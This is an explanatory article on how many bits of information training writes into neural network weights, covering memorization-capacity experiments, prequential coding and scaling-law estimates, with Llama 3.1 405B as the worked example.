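# How many bits of information training writes into neural network weights, and how this compares with evolution

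## What a bit in the weights means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them little by little until the network does something useful, such as predicting how a text continues. How much of the final weights came from training can be measured in bits, a unit from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. One bit is the information that halves the number of remaining possibilities. Natural selection also turns chance variation into something that works, and biologists have used the same unit to measure what it adds to genomes.

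The number of bits in a weight depends on what is being counted. A file that stores every weight with 16 binary digits takes up 16 bits of disk space per weight, whatever the training did. The most that anyone has got such a network to memorize is about 3.6 bits per weight, according to Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) in *How much do language models memorize?*. Ordinary training can add even less. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) described language models trained on 20 words or word pieces per weight using roughly 1 bit per weight.

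Part of the confusion arises because "bit" can mean either a unit of information or a binary digit, which is a 0 or a 1. A binary digit conveys a full bit of information only if both values were equally likely beforehand, and it conveys none if its value was already certain.

### The example model

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is convenient for calculation because Meta published both its size and the amount of text used to train it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 tokens per parameter. A token is a piece of text, such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and Llama 3 has a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000 of them. The model is "dense", meaning that it uses all its parameters to process every token.

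This example model has 405 billion weights. At 16 binary digits per weight, its file holds about 6.5 × 10^12 bits (810 gigabytes). Saving the same weights with 32 binary digits each would double the file size without changing what the model does. File size therefore reflects the number format as much as anything that happened in training.

### Loss, entropy and code length

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that actually follows had probability p, its surprise is log2(1/p) bits, which is 2 bits for a probability of 1/4 and about 10 bits for 1/1,000. The loss is the average surprise over many positions. An untrained model that gave 128,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 17 bits per token. Many papers use natural logarithms and give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so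 17 bits is about 11.8 nats.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates how steeply the loss changes as the weight increases, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a weight is 0.500, the loss rises at a rate of 2 bits per unit increase in the weight, and the step size is 0.01. The program subtracts 0.01 × 2, the weight becomes 0.480, and the loss should fall by about 0.04 bits. The program updates all the weights at once using a small batch of text, then repeats the process with the next batch.

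Entropy is the average surprise of a source to someone who knows its exact probabilities. If a toy language has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, their surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the weighted average is 1.75 bits. Shannon proved that entropy is also a lower bound on average code length. Code length is the number of bits a sender uses to describe something so that a receiver can rebuild it. In the toy language, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 reach this bound, because a long message takes about 1.75 binary digits per token.

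A sender who wrongly believed the four tokens were equally likely would use two digits for each, on average 0.25 more than necessary. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to describe samples from one distribution with a code built for another. A language model's loss on new text is the text's entropy plus such a divergence, and training can reduce only the divergence.

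The same measure works for weights. Before training, a weight might have any of 1,024 equally likely values. If any of 64 neighboring values would work equally well after training, its range has narrowed by a factor of 16, so the KL divergence is 4 bits, even if the file uses 16 digits to store the weight.

### Why every count needs a reference

The example model's file was as large before training as it is now, even though the network had not yet learned anything. An ordinary compression program would still have left most of the file's length, because the file held random numbers.

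Random starting weights normally come from a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. Anyone who has the program and a seed of, say, 64 bits can rebuild all 405 billion initial weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, to an observer with realistic computing time and no seed, the output of a good generator is almost perfectly unpredictable and has almost no structure to learn. If the numbers came from a physical noise source instead, no short seed would exist and the full description would be long, but it would still have nothing to do with the training text.

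Counting the bits that training or selection adds requires a reference distribution, the probabilities assumed before either has acted. The sender and receiver of a message encoding the weights or genome both already know this distribution, so it adds no bits, and only departures from it count. For a network, the usual choice is the distribution of random initial weights. For a genome, it is the gene frequencies that mutation and chance would have produced without selection.

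With such a reference, a huge network can hold very little information. Qiu and colleagues point out that a model with billions of parameters trained on only a few data points must be highly compressible. Its weights typically show no sign of this, since few are zero and rounding them too coarsely spoils the output. But if the training set were 1,000 tokens from the Llama 3 vocabulary, at 17 bits each, those 17,000 bits plus the seed and the training program would be enough to rerun the training and recover every weight. This method gives no useful limit for the example model, because its 15.6 trillion training tokens, at 17 bits each, take up about 40 times as much space as its file.

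*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) calls its reference a "pre-distribution" and requires only that it be fixed before anyone looks at the data. A new reference can change which of two models holds more information, so the choice matters somewhat more than a choice of unit, to which the paper likens the choice of code. Going from inches to centimeters multiplies every length by the same factor. If a company fine-tunes the example model on its own documents, the result may be only a few bits away from Meta's released weights. A measurement from random initial weights also counts everything that Meta's training put in the file. Both figures are correct, but a number of bits is hard to interpret without its reference.

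### Stored, selected and transmitted information

Even with a fixed reference distribution, three quantities are easy to confuse. Stored information is what the finished weights or genome contain beyond that reference. Selected information is how much narrower feedback made the range of outcomes than it would have been without feedback. Transmitted information is what passed through a specified channel, such as from data to weights or from parent to offspring.

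A combination lock has 1,024 possible combinations, and only one opens it. A searcher tries them one at a time, without repeats, and writes down the one that works. Because all combinations were equally likely beforehand, the note stores log2(1,024) = 10 bits.

Finding the right combination takes 512.5 tries on average. Each try gets a yes or a no, which can carry at most one bit, so the channel from lock to searcher could carry about 512 bits. It carries exactly 10, wherever the right combination comes in the order. The first refusal carries only log2(1,024/1,023), or about 0.0014 bits, because it was nearly certain in advance. Each later refusal carries more than the one before, and the success carries the rest of the 10 bits. Sutera (2019), in *Information theory and coding*, does the same calculation for a submarine hidden on a grid of 64 squares, where hits and misses always add up to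 6 bits. A searcher who could ask an informant "is it in the upper half?" and keep halving the possibilities would get the lock's 10 bits from ten answers, so the number of answers is a poor measure of how much a searcher learns.

Counting eliminated candidates is no better as a measure. After 512 failed tries, half of the 1,024 combinations have been eliminated, but that gives only one bit. The successful try eliminates all the other remaining candidates at once and brings the selected information to 10 bits.

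The stored and selected amounts no longer agree if the lock is worn and four of its 1,024 combinations open it. The searcher needs 205 tries on average, and the note still holds a 10-bit combination. But a random guess would open this lock one time in 256, so feedback accounts for only log2(256) = 8 bits. The other two bits specify which of the four working combinations the searcher found first, which depends on the order of the search. In a neural network, the random initial weights and the order of the training data play the same role as the search order.

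Bernstein and Yue (2021) apply this reasoning to classifiers in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*. They define the information content as log(1/P), where P is the probability that a randomly drawn weight setting fits the training set without error. If N settings are equally likely and K of them fit, this is log N − log K, the same subtraction as for the worn lock. Counting parameters gives only log N.

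Their definition also corresponds to a real code. Suppose a seeded generator draws weight settings until one of them fits. The seed and the number of the successful draw are enough to rebuild that solution, and the expected number of draws is 1/P. For the worn lock that is 256 draws, which takes about eight binary digits to write instead of ten. Bad luck can lengthen the code, but with 99.9% probability it adds no more than about ten bits, which would matter for a lock but is negligible for a network. Nobody could carry out this search for a large model, since the expected number of draws doubles with every bit, but it shows that a solution with a long raw listing can have a short description.

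Some of the redundancy in networks is easy to find. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's behavior. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! equivalent orderings, so the choice of ordering accounts for about 8,500 bits. That is a small fraction of the 16 million bits in a 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights stored at 16 bits each. Bernstein and Yue conclude that this symmetry does not explain why very wide networks generalize, because the number of possible weight settings grows much faster with width than the number of reorderings.

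### Mutual information between data and weights

Shannon's theory already has a measure of what one random quantity reveals about another, and it looks made for this problem. The mutual information between a dataset D and the trained weights W is the uncertainty about the dataset minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the weights:

I(D; W) = H(D) − H(D | W),

where H stands for entropy. In the terms above, it is the information transmitted from data to weights. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely datasets, and that training sends them in groups of 16 to the same final weights. Only 64 outcomes are possible, the weights leave 16 candidates open, and the mutual information is 10 − 4 = 6 bits. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) describes the extremes: weights that memorize the dataset, and weights that are constant or pure noise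 and so hold nothing about it. A low value, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes, means that the training algorithm gives more stable results across different training sets.

Mutual information becomes a problematic measure when training is deterministic. If the seed and data order are fixed, the dataset exactly determines the final weights. Changing one comma in the text would almost certainly change some weight, if only in its last digit. In principle, the weights therefore identify the dataset completely, so H(D | W) is zero and the mutual information equals the dataset's full entropy.

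*Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues, 2021) examines a setting in which examples come in pairs and a coin toss decides which member of each pair goes into the training set. With 1,000 pairs, there are 1,000 bits of choice. If every set of tosses leads to different weights, as is likely, the mutual information between tosses and weights is 1,000 bits, whether the network has found a simple rule or memorized every example. Harutyunyan and colleagues propose measuring the information in the network's predictions instead, which leaves out details of the weights that never affect an answer.

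If the weights are real numbers with endless digits, the mutual information between the dataset and the weights can be infinite, as *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* notes. *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (2020) gives the technical condition, a failure of "absolute continuity". Roughly, the pairs of dataset and weights that actually occur would have probability zero if one drew the two independently. Real computers store finitely many digits, which limits the mutual information to the size of the file, 6.5 × 10^12 bits for the example model. Adding random noise to the weights would lower the mutual information, but by an amount that depends on how much noise one adds.

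Mutual information is also hard to measure in practice, because it is an average over all the datasets that might have occurred, and Meta trained its model on only one. Morris and colleagues point out that nobody can measure an entropy from a single sample. Achille and colleagues show that their own measure, the KL divergence from a reference distribution, equals mutual information when it is averaged over datasets and the reference is the average distribution of trained weights. Computing that reference would require the probability of every possible training set.

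The measure can also give an answer that seems wrong. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength using only the rules and its own play. By this measure it learned next to nothing, because the rules never vary and so leave no uncertainty about the input for the weights to reduce. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, also gives a small figure, because a short program containing the rules and the training algorithm can regenerate the weights. Finzi and colleagues reject the conclusion that AlphaZero learned so little. They argue that both theories assume unlimited computing power, and that a measure of learning has to take into account how much computation the observer can do.

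Most attempts to measure the information in a real network therefore use code lengths for one particular model and dataset. Morris and colleagues replace entropies with the compressed size of data under a trained model, and Achille and colleagues compute a KL divergence from a reference distribution they choose. A code of a given length for the weights shows that a description of that length exists, but someone may still find a shorter one.

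## Memorization experiments: how much a weight can hold

Ordinary text is a poor test of storage because nobody knows its entropy. When a language model assigns a training sentence a short code length, the weights may contain that sentence, or the model may have learned enough English to guess it. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on sequences of random tokens, drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The entropy of such a sequence depends only on its length. Learning one sequence doesn't help predict another, so a model can predict a sequence well only if its weights contain information about that sequence.

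### Training on random tokens

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used the same method in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, with sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token has an entropy of log2(2,048) = 11 bits, which makes 704 bits per sequence. If a trained model brings the code length of one sequence down to 100 bits, the other 604 must be in the weights. For a sequence x with code length ℓ(x), the memorized bits are

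m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x)),

and the total for a training set is the sum over its sequences. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences from outside the training set. The models saved less than 0.25 bits per sequence on these, so the savings on the training set came from storage.

Experimenters find the capacity by repeating the training with larger and larger datasets. The model can memorize a small dataset completely, so the total number of bits stored rises with every sequence added. Once the dataset exceeds what the model can hold, the total levels off or falls, and its highest value is the capacity. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, 197,000 trainable weights stored 620,000 bits from 2,048 sequences, the same number from 4,096, and 653,000 from 8,192, although the last set contained four times as much information as the first.

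Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers, the standard design for language models, for a million steps each and found this plateau at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Across all their experiments, including some on real text, they trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 binary digits raised the average only from about 3.5 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

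The plateau is far below the number of digits per weight because the network has to retrieve stored information through a fixed series of calculations. Each weight affects many predictions, and gradient descent has to find values that still let the network retrieve the information.

### Facts in synthetic biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity in facts instead. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A program turned these details into short English biographies, using randomly chosen sentence templates in random order, so two biographies of the same person were rarely identical.

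With 2 genders, 67,200 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, there are about 2.1 × 10^14 possible combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. If a dataset uses 1 million of the 160 million possible names, knowing which ones adds about log2(160) = 7.3 bits per person. A model that has learned everything about these million people therefore stores about 55 million bits.

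Most models learn only part of this, so Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the stored amount from the loss. They added up a model's surprise at the name and at the six attribute values, and ignored the words in between. With losses in bits, the facts learned per person come to

(log2 of possible names − loss on the name) + (47.6 − loss on the values).

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached a peak of at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit.

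The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits has several possible causes. The random-token test counts every stored token, but a model trained on biographies also has to learn the sentence templates and the lists of cities and universities, which aren't counted. The biography model must also store each fact in a more usable form. A random token always follows the same tokens, while a birth date has to be recalled after many different wordings. After some fine-tuning, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could also answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" The amount of repetition differs too, and in Tan and colleagues' longest run on 4,096 sequences, each sequence came up about 32,000 times. Varied wording itself doesn't seem to cause the gap, since models that saw one unchanging biography per person stored slightly less than 2 bits per parameter.

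### Fewer digits per weight

Rounding the weights of a trained model to fewer binary digits, known as quantization, shows how much precision the stored facts need. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models with 16 digits per weight. Rounding to 8 digits barely changed the capacity, so the discarded digits held almost none of the 2 bits each weight stored. Rounding to 4 digits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight, even though 4 digits can hold 4 bits. Training had not placed the weights on the 16 levels that 4 digits allow, so rounding shifted nearly all of them and garbled many of the facts.

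A network can also use low-precision weights from the start of training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) recounts that researchers have trained competitive networks with two-valued weights and language models with ternary weights (−1, 0 or 1). A ternary weight can hold at most log2(3) ≈ 1.58 bits.

In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) measured how much such models actually store. They trained models with 2.5 million to 50 million parameters on synthetic biographies at several precisions and compared each with a 16-digit model of the same size. Models with 8-digit weights stored 75% to 98% as much as the 16-digit models. With 4-digit weights, the share fell from 89% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest, and with ternary weights it fell from 36% to 6%.

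These losses differed between model sizes even though the number of facts per weight was the same, which suggests that they did not come from a limit on what a coarse weight can hold. Paudel and Sheshappanavar therefore tracked capacity during training. The larger ternary models first learned many facts, then lost most of them when the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, stayed too long in a harmful range. A different learning-rate schedule multiplied capacity by 2.7 at 25 million parameters and by 4.3 at 50 million. The lowest figures therefore reflect unstable training, and the true limit for ternary weights may be much higher.

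The ordinary loss barely reflected this drop in capacity. In the 25-million-parameter ternary model, capacity was one-eleventh of what it was at 16 digits, but the loss was only about 0.66 bits per token higher. If a 4-digit copy of a language model still writes fluently, 4 bits per weight are enough to encode that fluency, but the copy may have lost many of the original's facts.

### Training length, placement and rank

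Tan and colleagues studied how much private data someone could recover from an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people train on top of a frozen model and often share as a separate file. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, LoRA trains two thin tables, 1,000 by r and r by 1,000, and adds their product to the original. With a rank r of 16, it trains 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

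They pretrained a model of 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained either the whole model or an adapter on random tokens. The table gives the bits stored per trainable weight after three lengths of training. A transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each position separately.

| Trained part | Trainable weights | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
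|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP parts, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention parts, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

The 3.95 bits for the whole model is close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues measured at the same precision. Short training underestimates capacity, by 14% to 34% for the LoRA runs at 16,000 steps. The figures in the table still grew by 2% to 7% between 128,000 and 256,000 steps, so they are lower limits on what each setup could store with more training.

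Where an adapter is placed affects how much it stores, even when the number of weights is about the same. The MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter, and more than four times as much in a shorter test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Attention weights may fill more slowly rather than hold less. The gap in the table narrows as training continues, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without MLPs could reach about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, though they were well behind models with MLPs after 100. Total storage also grew with rank, slightly faster than the number of weights did.

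How much an adapter can store also depends on the frozen model beneath it. A rank-16 adapter stored 0.71 bits per weight on a randomly initialized base, compared with 2.80 on the Wikipedia-trained one. The random base's output numbers were so small that the model could not give any token a probability above about 2%, which is 43 times the chance level of 1 in 2,048. The adapter could therefore save at most about log2(43), or 5.4, of each token's 11 bits. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that multiplied all the outputs, the adapter on the random base stored 3.23 bits per weight, slightly more than on the trained base with the same addition. Pretraining had therefore supplied a suitable output scale but no extra capacity for random data.

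### A lower figure from random labels

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower number. It studies grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. To estimate capacity, Song and Ye trained small transformers to give a random label to each of up to 9,300 random four-token inputs. A straight line fitted to the results has a slope of 0.785 bits per parameter, or 0.83 if it has to pass through zero. Both are less than a quarter of the plateau for random tokens.

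Several of Song and Ye's settings work against memorization. With their weight decay of 1.0 and learning rate of 0.001, every step shrank each weight by 0.1%, so a weight would lose almost two-thirds of its value in 1,000 steps unless the data kept pushing it back up. Tan and colleagues used no weight decay in their capacity runs. Song and Ye also used dropout, which randomly switched off a fifth of the signals in part of each layer during training, and they stopped a run when its loss had not improved noticeably for 100 passes through the data.

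The scoring was stricter too. Only the label counted, for up to about 6.8 bits per example, and an example's score could be negative. If a model gave the correct label a probability of 1 in 100,000, it lost about 9.8 bits, more than it gained from a perfectly memorized label. The models were tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. A coding error also disabled their position signals, which made it harder for them to tell apart inputs with the same tokens in a different order.

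Weight decay and dropout seem the most likely main causes, since both directly oppose memorization. Early stopping probably explains less, because even Tan and colleagues' shortest runs on the same small model were usually within a third of their final values. But Song and Ye did not measure capacity without these settings, and they describe their maxima as amounts the models achieved, not as the most the architecture could store.

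### Whether capacity grows in proportion to size

All of these figures assume that capacity is proportional to the number of weights. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute this. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the narrowest model that could memorize each dataset perfectly. As the number of facts increased from 45 to 49,920, the required width grew only logarithmically. They blame the less favorable results of earlier studies on short training and limited tuning of training settings.

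The width result leaves out the embedding table, which has one row of weights for every person, place or relation in the data. If the other weights were the only ones, the bits per weight would grow without limit, which is impossible if each weight has a fixed number of digits. But the table gets longer as the dataset grows. If its length is proportional to the number of facts N, it has roughly N × log N weights. The facts also contain roughly N × log N bits, since naming one of N possible answers takes log2(N) bits. The bits per weight, counting all the weights, would then stay about constant.

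Basareh and colleagues cite a theorem that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. Arbitrary yes-or-no labels for N facts contain N bits, so each parameter must hold about √N bits, which is a million bits per weight for a trillion facts. The theorem is correct for weights with enough digits, but it has little bearing on a network with 16-bit weights.

### The example model's capacity

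At 3.6 bits per parameter, the example model's 405 billion parameters could store about 1.5 × 10^12 bits, or roughly 180 gigabytes, which is 22% of its 16-digit file. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter, they could store 8.1 × 10^11 bits of facts. Both calculations assume that a constant measured on small models holds for a model at least 270 times larger. A better training method might store more, and the only firm upper limit is the file size of 6.5 × 10^12 bits.

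The model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so 1.5 × 10^12 bits comes to less than a tenth of a bit per token. It can therefore have memorized at most a small fraction of its training text word for word.

The example model may well have stored much less than its capacity. In the random-token experiments, storage was the only way to lower the loss, and the models saw the same sequences thousands of times. Web text repeats some facts a million times and others hardly at all. Song and Ye found that memorization time rises exponentially with the share of capacity a dataset takes up. By their formula, filling 10% takes about 37 passes through the data, and filling half takes about 3,100. These numbers don't apply directly to the example model, because larger models need fewer repetitions. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that large models can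 memorize a sequence after seeing it once.

Junk text in the training data also reduces how much a model stores from the useful text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk, models stored 20 times less about people whose facts appeared 100 times than they did without the junk. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, they stored only 1.3 times less. Putting a special marker before the useful text, much as a website's name might precede its articles, reduced the loss from 20 times to two.

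Ordinary text also has patterns, and learning them often lowers the loss faster than storing examples does. Song and Ye's smaller models learned the rule of modular division without first memorizing the training set, even when, by Song and Ye's estimate, the models had room to memorize it. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize particular texts until their capacity is full, then memorize less and begin to generalize. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues from theory, not measurement, that the capacity structured knowledge leaves for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters.

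Real models show a link between size and factual knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models of known size on questions ranging from common knowledge to obscure details, and found that the logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Li combines this with the 2-bit figure to argue that a model needs at least a certain number of weights to know a given number of facts. A model with that many weights may still know fewer facts, because it may not be filled to capacity. For example, the language models that Qiu and colleagues compressed to roughly 1 bit per weight were using less than a third of the random-token capacity.

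## Compressing the training run: how much structure a model has learned

A model trained on ordinary text uses an unknown share of its capacity. One way to estimate how much it has learned is to look for a short message from which a receiver could rebuild it. If a 50-gigabyte message were enough to rebuild the example model, training would have added at most 50 gigabytes of information, even though the model's file is 810 gigabytes.

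### Model bits and data bits

According to the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best explanation of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting the explanation itself. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a model H, then describes the data x with a code built from that model's predictions. The total length is

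L(H) + log2(1/P(x | H)),

where L(H) is the code length of the model and P(x | H) is the probability it gives to the data.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Without a model, 1,000 tosses take 1,000 bits to record. Stating the coin's bias to the nearest percent takes about 7 bits, and the tosses then take about 469, for a total of 476. Stating the bias to 50 decimal places would take 166 bits and save almost nothing on the tosses, raising the total to about 635.

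The example model's training text is about 2.7 × 10^14 bits long at 17 bits per token. The loss formulas discussed below predict that the trained model can encode this text in about 2.6 or 2.7 bits per token, or some 4 × 10^13 bits in all. The total is still less than a fifth of the original after adding the model's file, which is 6.5 × 10^12 bits. But the file's length is a poor value for L(H), because the file was just as long before training. A better code describes how training produced the weights instead of listing them.

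### Coding the text while the model trains

Prequential coding transmits a trained model without sending any weights. Only the sender has the training text, but the sender and receiver have the same training program and seed, so they start with identical random networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the untrained network's predictions, at about 17 bits per token. The receiver decodes it, and both sides train their networks on it. The networks are still identical and now predict slightly better, so the second batch takes fewer bits. After the last batch, the receiver has both the text and the trained model.

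The message length is the sum of the losses on all the batches, each measured just before the model trains on that batch. It is the whole area under the curve of loss against tokens seen. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the idea of predicting first and updating afterwards to the statistician Philip Dawid, who published it in 1984.

For example, suppose both sides predict heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing h heads in n tosses. If the coin lands heads eight times in a row, the successive predictions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9. Their product is 1/9, so the eight tosses take log2(9) ≈ 3.2 bits instead of eight, without either side being told the coin's bias.

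Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied the method to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. One of their tests used the 60,000 labeled training images of handwritten digits in MNIST. The receiver already had the images, so the sender had to transmit only the labels. Encoding each label as one of ten equally likely digits would take about 199,000 bits in total. Prequential coding took 4,100 bits, about 2% as many, and the resulting network classified 99.5% of new images correctly. Since the receiver can also rebuild the network, the labels added at most 4,100 bits to its weights.

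The same limit is useless for language models. The example model's prequential code would be about 4 × 10^13 bits long, six times the size of its file, because it reproduces all 15.6 trillion tokens exactly. Most of that length is the entropy of the text, which would remain even if the model had nothing left to learn.

### The area above the final loss

A common shortcut is to subtract the part of the message that belongs to the text. If the receiver already had the final model, the text would take only as many bits as that model's total loss on it. The remainder is an estimate of what the model learned:

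learned bits ≈ sum over all batches of (loss just before training on the batch − final model's loss on the batch).

On the graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. In the coin example, the final prediction gives heads a probability of 9/10. If that prediction had been used from the start, the eight tosses would have taken 1.2 bits, so the estimate is 3.2 − 1.2, or about 2 bits. The area is large only when the loss keeps falling for a long time. It is near zero for random text, because the loss never falls, and small for endlessly repeated text, because the loss falls almost at once.

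The subtraction gives a number of bits, but it doesn't produce a message from which a receiver could rebuild the model. It is justified by a theorem about shortest possible descriptions. The length for the model and data together, minus the length for the data given the model, equals the length for the model, up to small terms. Finzi and colleagues point out that real codes only give upper limits on those shortest lengths, and the difference between two upper limits is not itself an upper limit. For example, if the shortest lengths are 100 and 80 bits, the model accounts for 20, but codes of 105 and 95 bits would give an estimate of 10, which is too low. Even when the estimate is right, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a program of that length could rebuild the model in a reasonable time.

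*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports part of the shortcut by proving that prequential regret, the extra bits compared with using the best model from the start, is an upper limit on a description length for the trained parameters. But that description length is relative to the distribution of weights that the same training algorithm would produce on the same inputs, so the proof doesn't give the number of bits that training adds to random initial weights.

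How researchers measure the final loss also affects what the area counts. For models that see each text only once, Finzi and colleagues used the final model's loss on fresh text in place of its loss on the training text. The area then includes grammar, common facts and anything else that helps predict later text, but not a memorized phone number that never comes up again. In the random-token experiments, by contrast, nothing the models stored was useful for predicting anything else.

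### The area for the example model

The loss of language models falls so regularly that the area can be calculated from a formula. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted their final losses, in nats, with

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Within one training run N is fixed, so the first two terms are constant and cancel when the final loss is subtracted. The last term can also be written as (D0/D)^b, where D0 is the number of tokens at which it equals 1 nat.

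After u tokens, the loss is above its final value by (D0/u)^b − (D0/D)^b. Adding this up from u = 0 to u = D means integrating it. For b between 0 and 1, the integral of the falling part is D0^b × D^(1−b)/(1−b). The constant part comes to D × (D0/D)^b, which equals D0^b × D^(1−b). Subtracting one from the other gives

area = b/(1−b) × D0^b × D^(1−b).

The formula gives an infinite loss at the start of training, which no real model has. This barely affects the result for the example model, because the first billion tokens contribute less than 1% of the calculated area.

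Hoffmann and colleagues' constants are b = 0.2849 and D0 = 1.49 billion tokens. After D = 15.6 trillion tokens, (D0/D)^b is 0.0716 nats, or 0.103 bits. Multiplying by b/(1−b), which is 0.398, gives 0.041 bits per training token. The total for the run is 6.4 × 10^11 bits, or 1.6 bits per parameter.

The printed version of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper rounds b to 0.28, which is enough to make the formula fit the data noticeably worse. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found the unrounded constants in comments in the original paper's source file. They also recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors in one of its graphs and refitted the formula. Their constants differed even from the unrounded ones, because the original fitting program had stopped too early.

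| Constants | b | D0 (billion tokens) | Area (bits) | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.28 | 2.2 | 7.3 × 10^11 | 1.8 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.2849 | 1.5 | 6.4 × 10^11 | 1.6 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3658 | 1.2 | 4.0 × 10^11 | 1.0 |

The refit is probably the most reliable. Its constants imply that the best use of a computing budget is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues tried. The unrounded constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on balancing parameters and data is robust to changes in the analysis. The area is more sensitive to such changes because it depends on the individual constants.

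All three figures also depend on extrapolating far beyond the original experiments, in which the largest models had about 16 billion parameters and the longest runs used 500 billion tokens, about one-thirtieth of what Meta used. The formula also describes the loss at the end of a run, not partway through. Halfway through a long run, the loss is usually somewhat higher than at the end of a run half as long, because the learning rate is still high, so the real area would be larger than the calculated one.

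The horizontal line also has to be at the model's final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the area as lying above the asymptotic loss, the level that the curve approaches. The two levels are the same for a model that has stopped improving, but the example model was still improving. Measuring from its asymptotic loss would multiply the area by 1/b, which is 3.5 with the unrounded constants, and the extra bits would represent improvements that the model had not yet made.

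### Epiplexity: structure that a limited observer can find

Finzi and colleagues use the two-part code to define epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". They consider every program that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and generate samples, within a fixed number of computing steps. For each program, they add its length to the average code length of the data under its predictions. The program with the smallest total is the best description of the data possible within that computing limit. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits in the total are the "time-bounded entropy", which is noise to an observer with the same limit.

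For a million fair coin tosses, the best program is a few lines long and makes all outcomes equally likely, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is a million bits. For a fixed pattern such as 010101, both are close to zero. Nobody can search all possible programs to find the best one for real data, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes and, for each computing budget, chose the one with the smallest estimated sum of epiplexity and entropy. Their figures therefore depend on the type of network and how well they tuned it.

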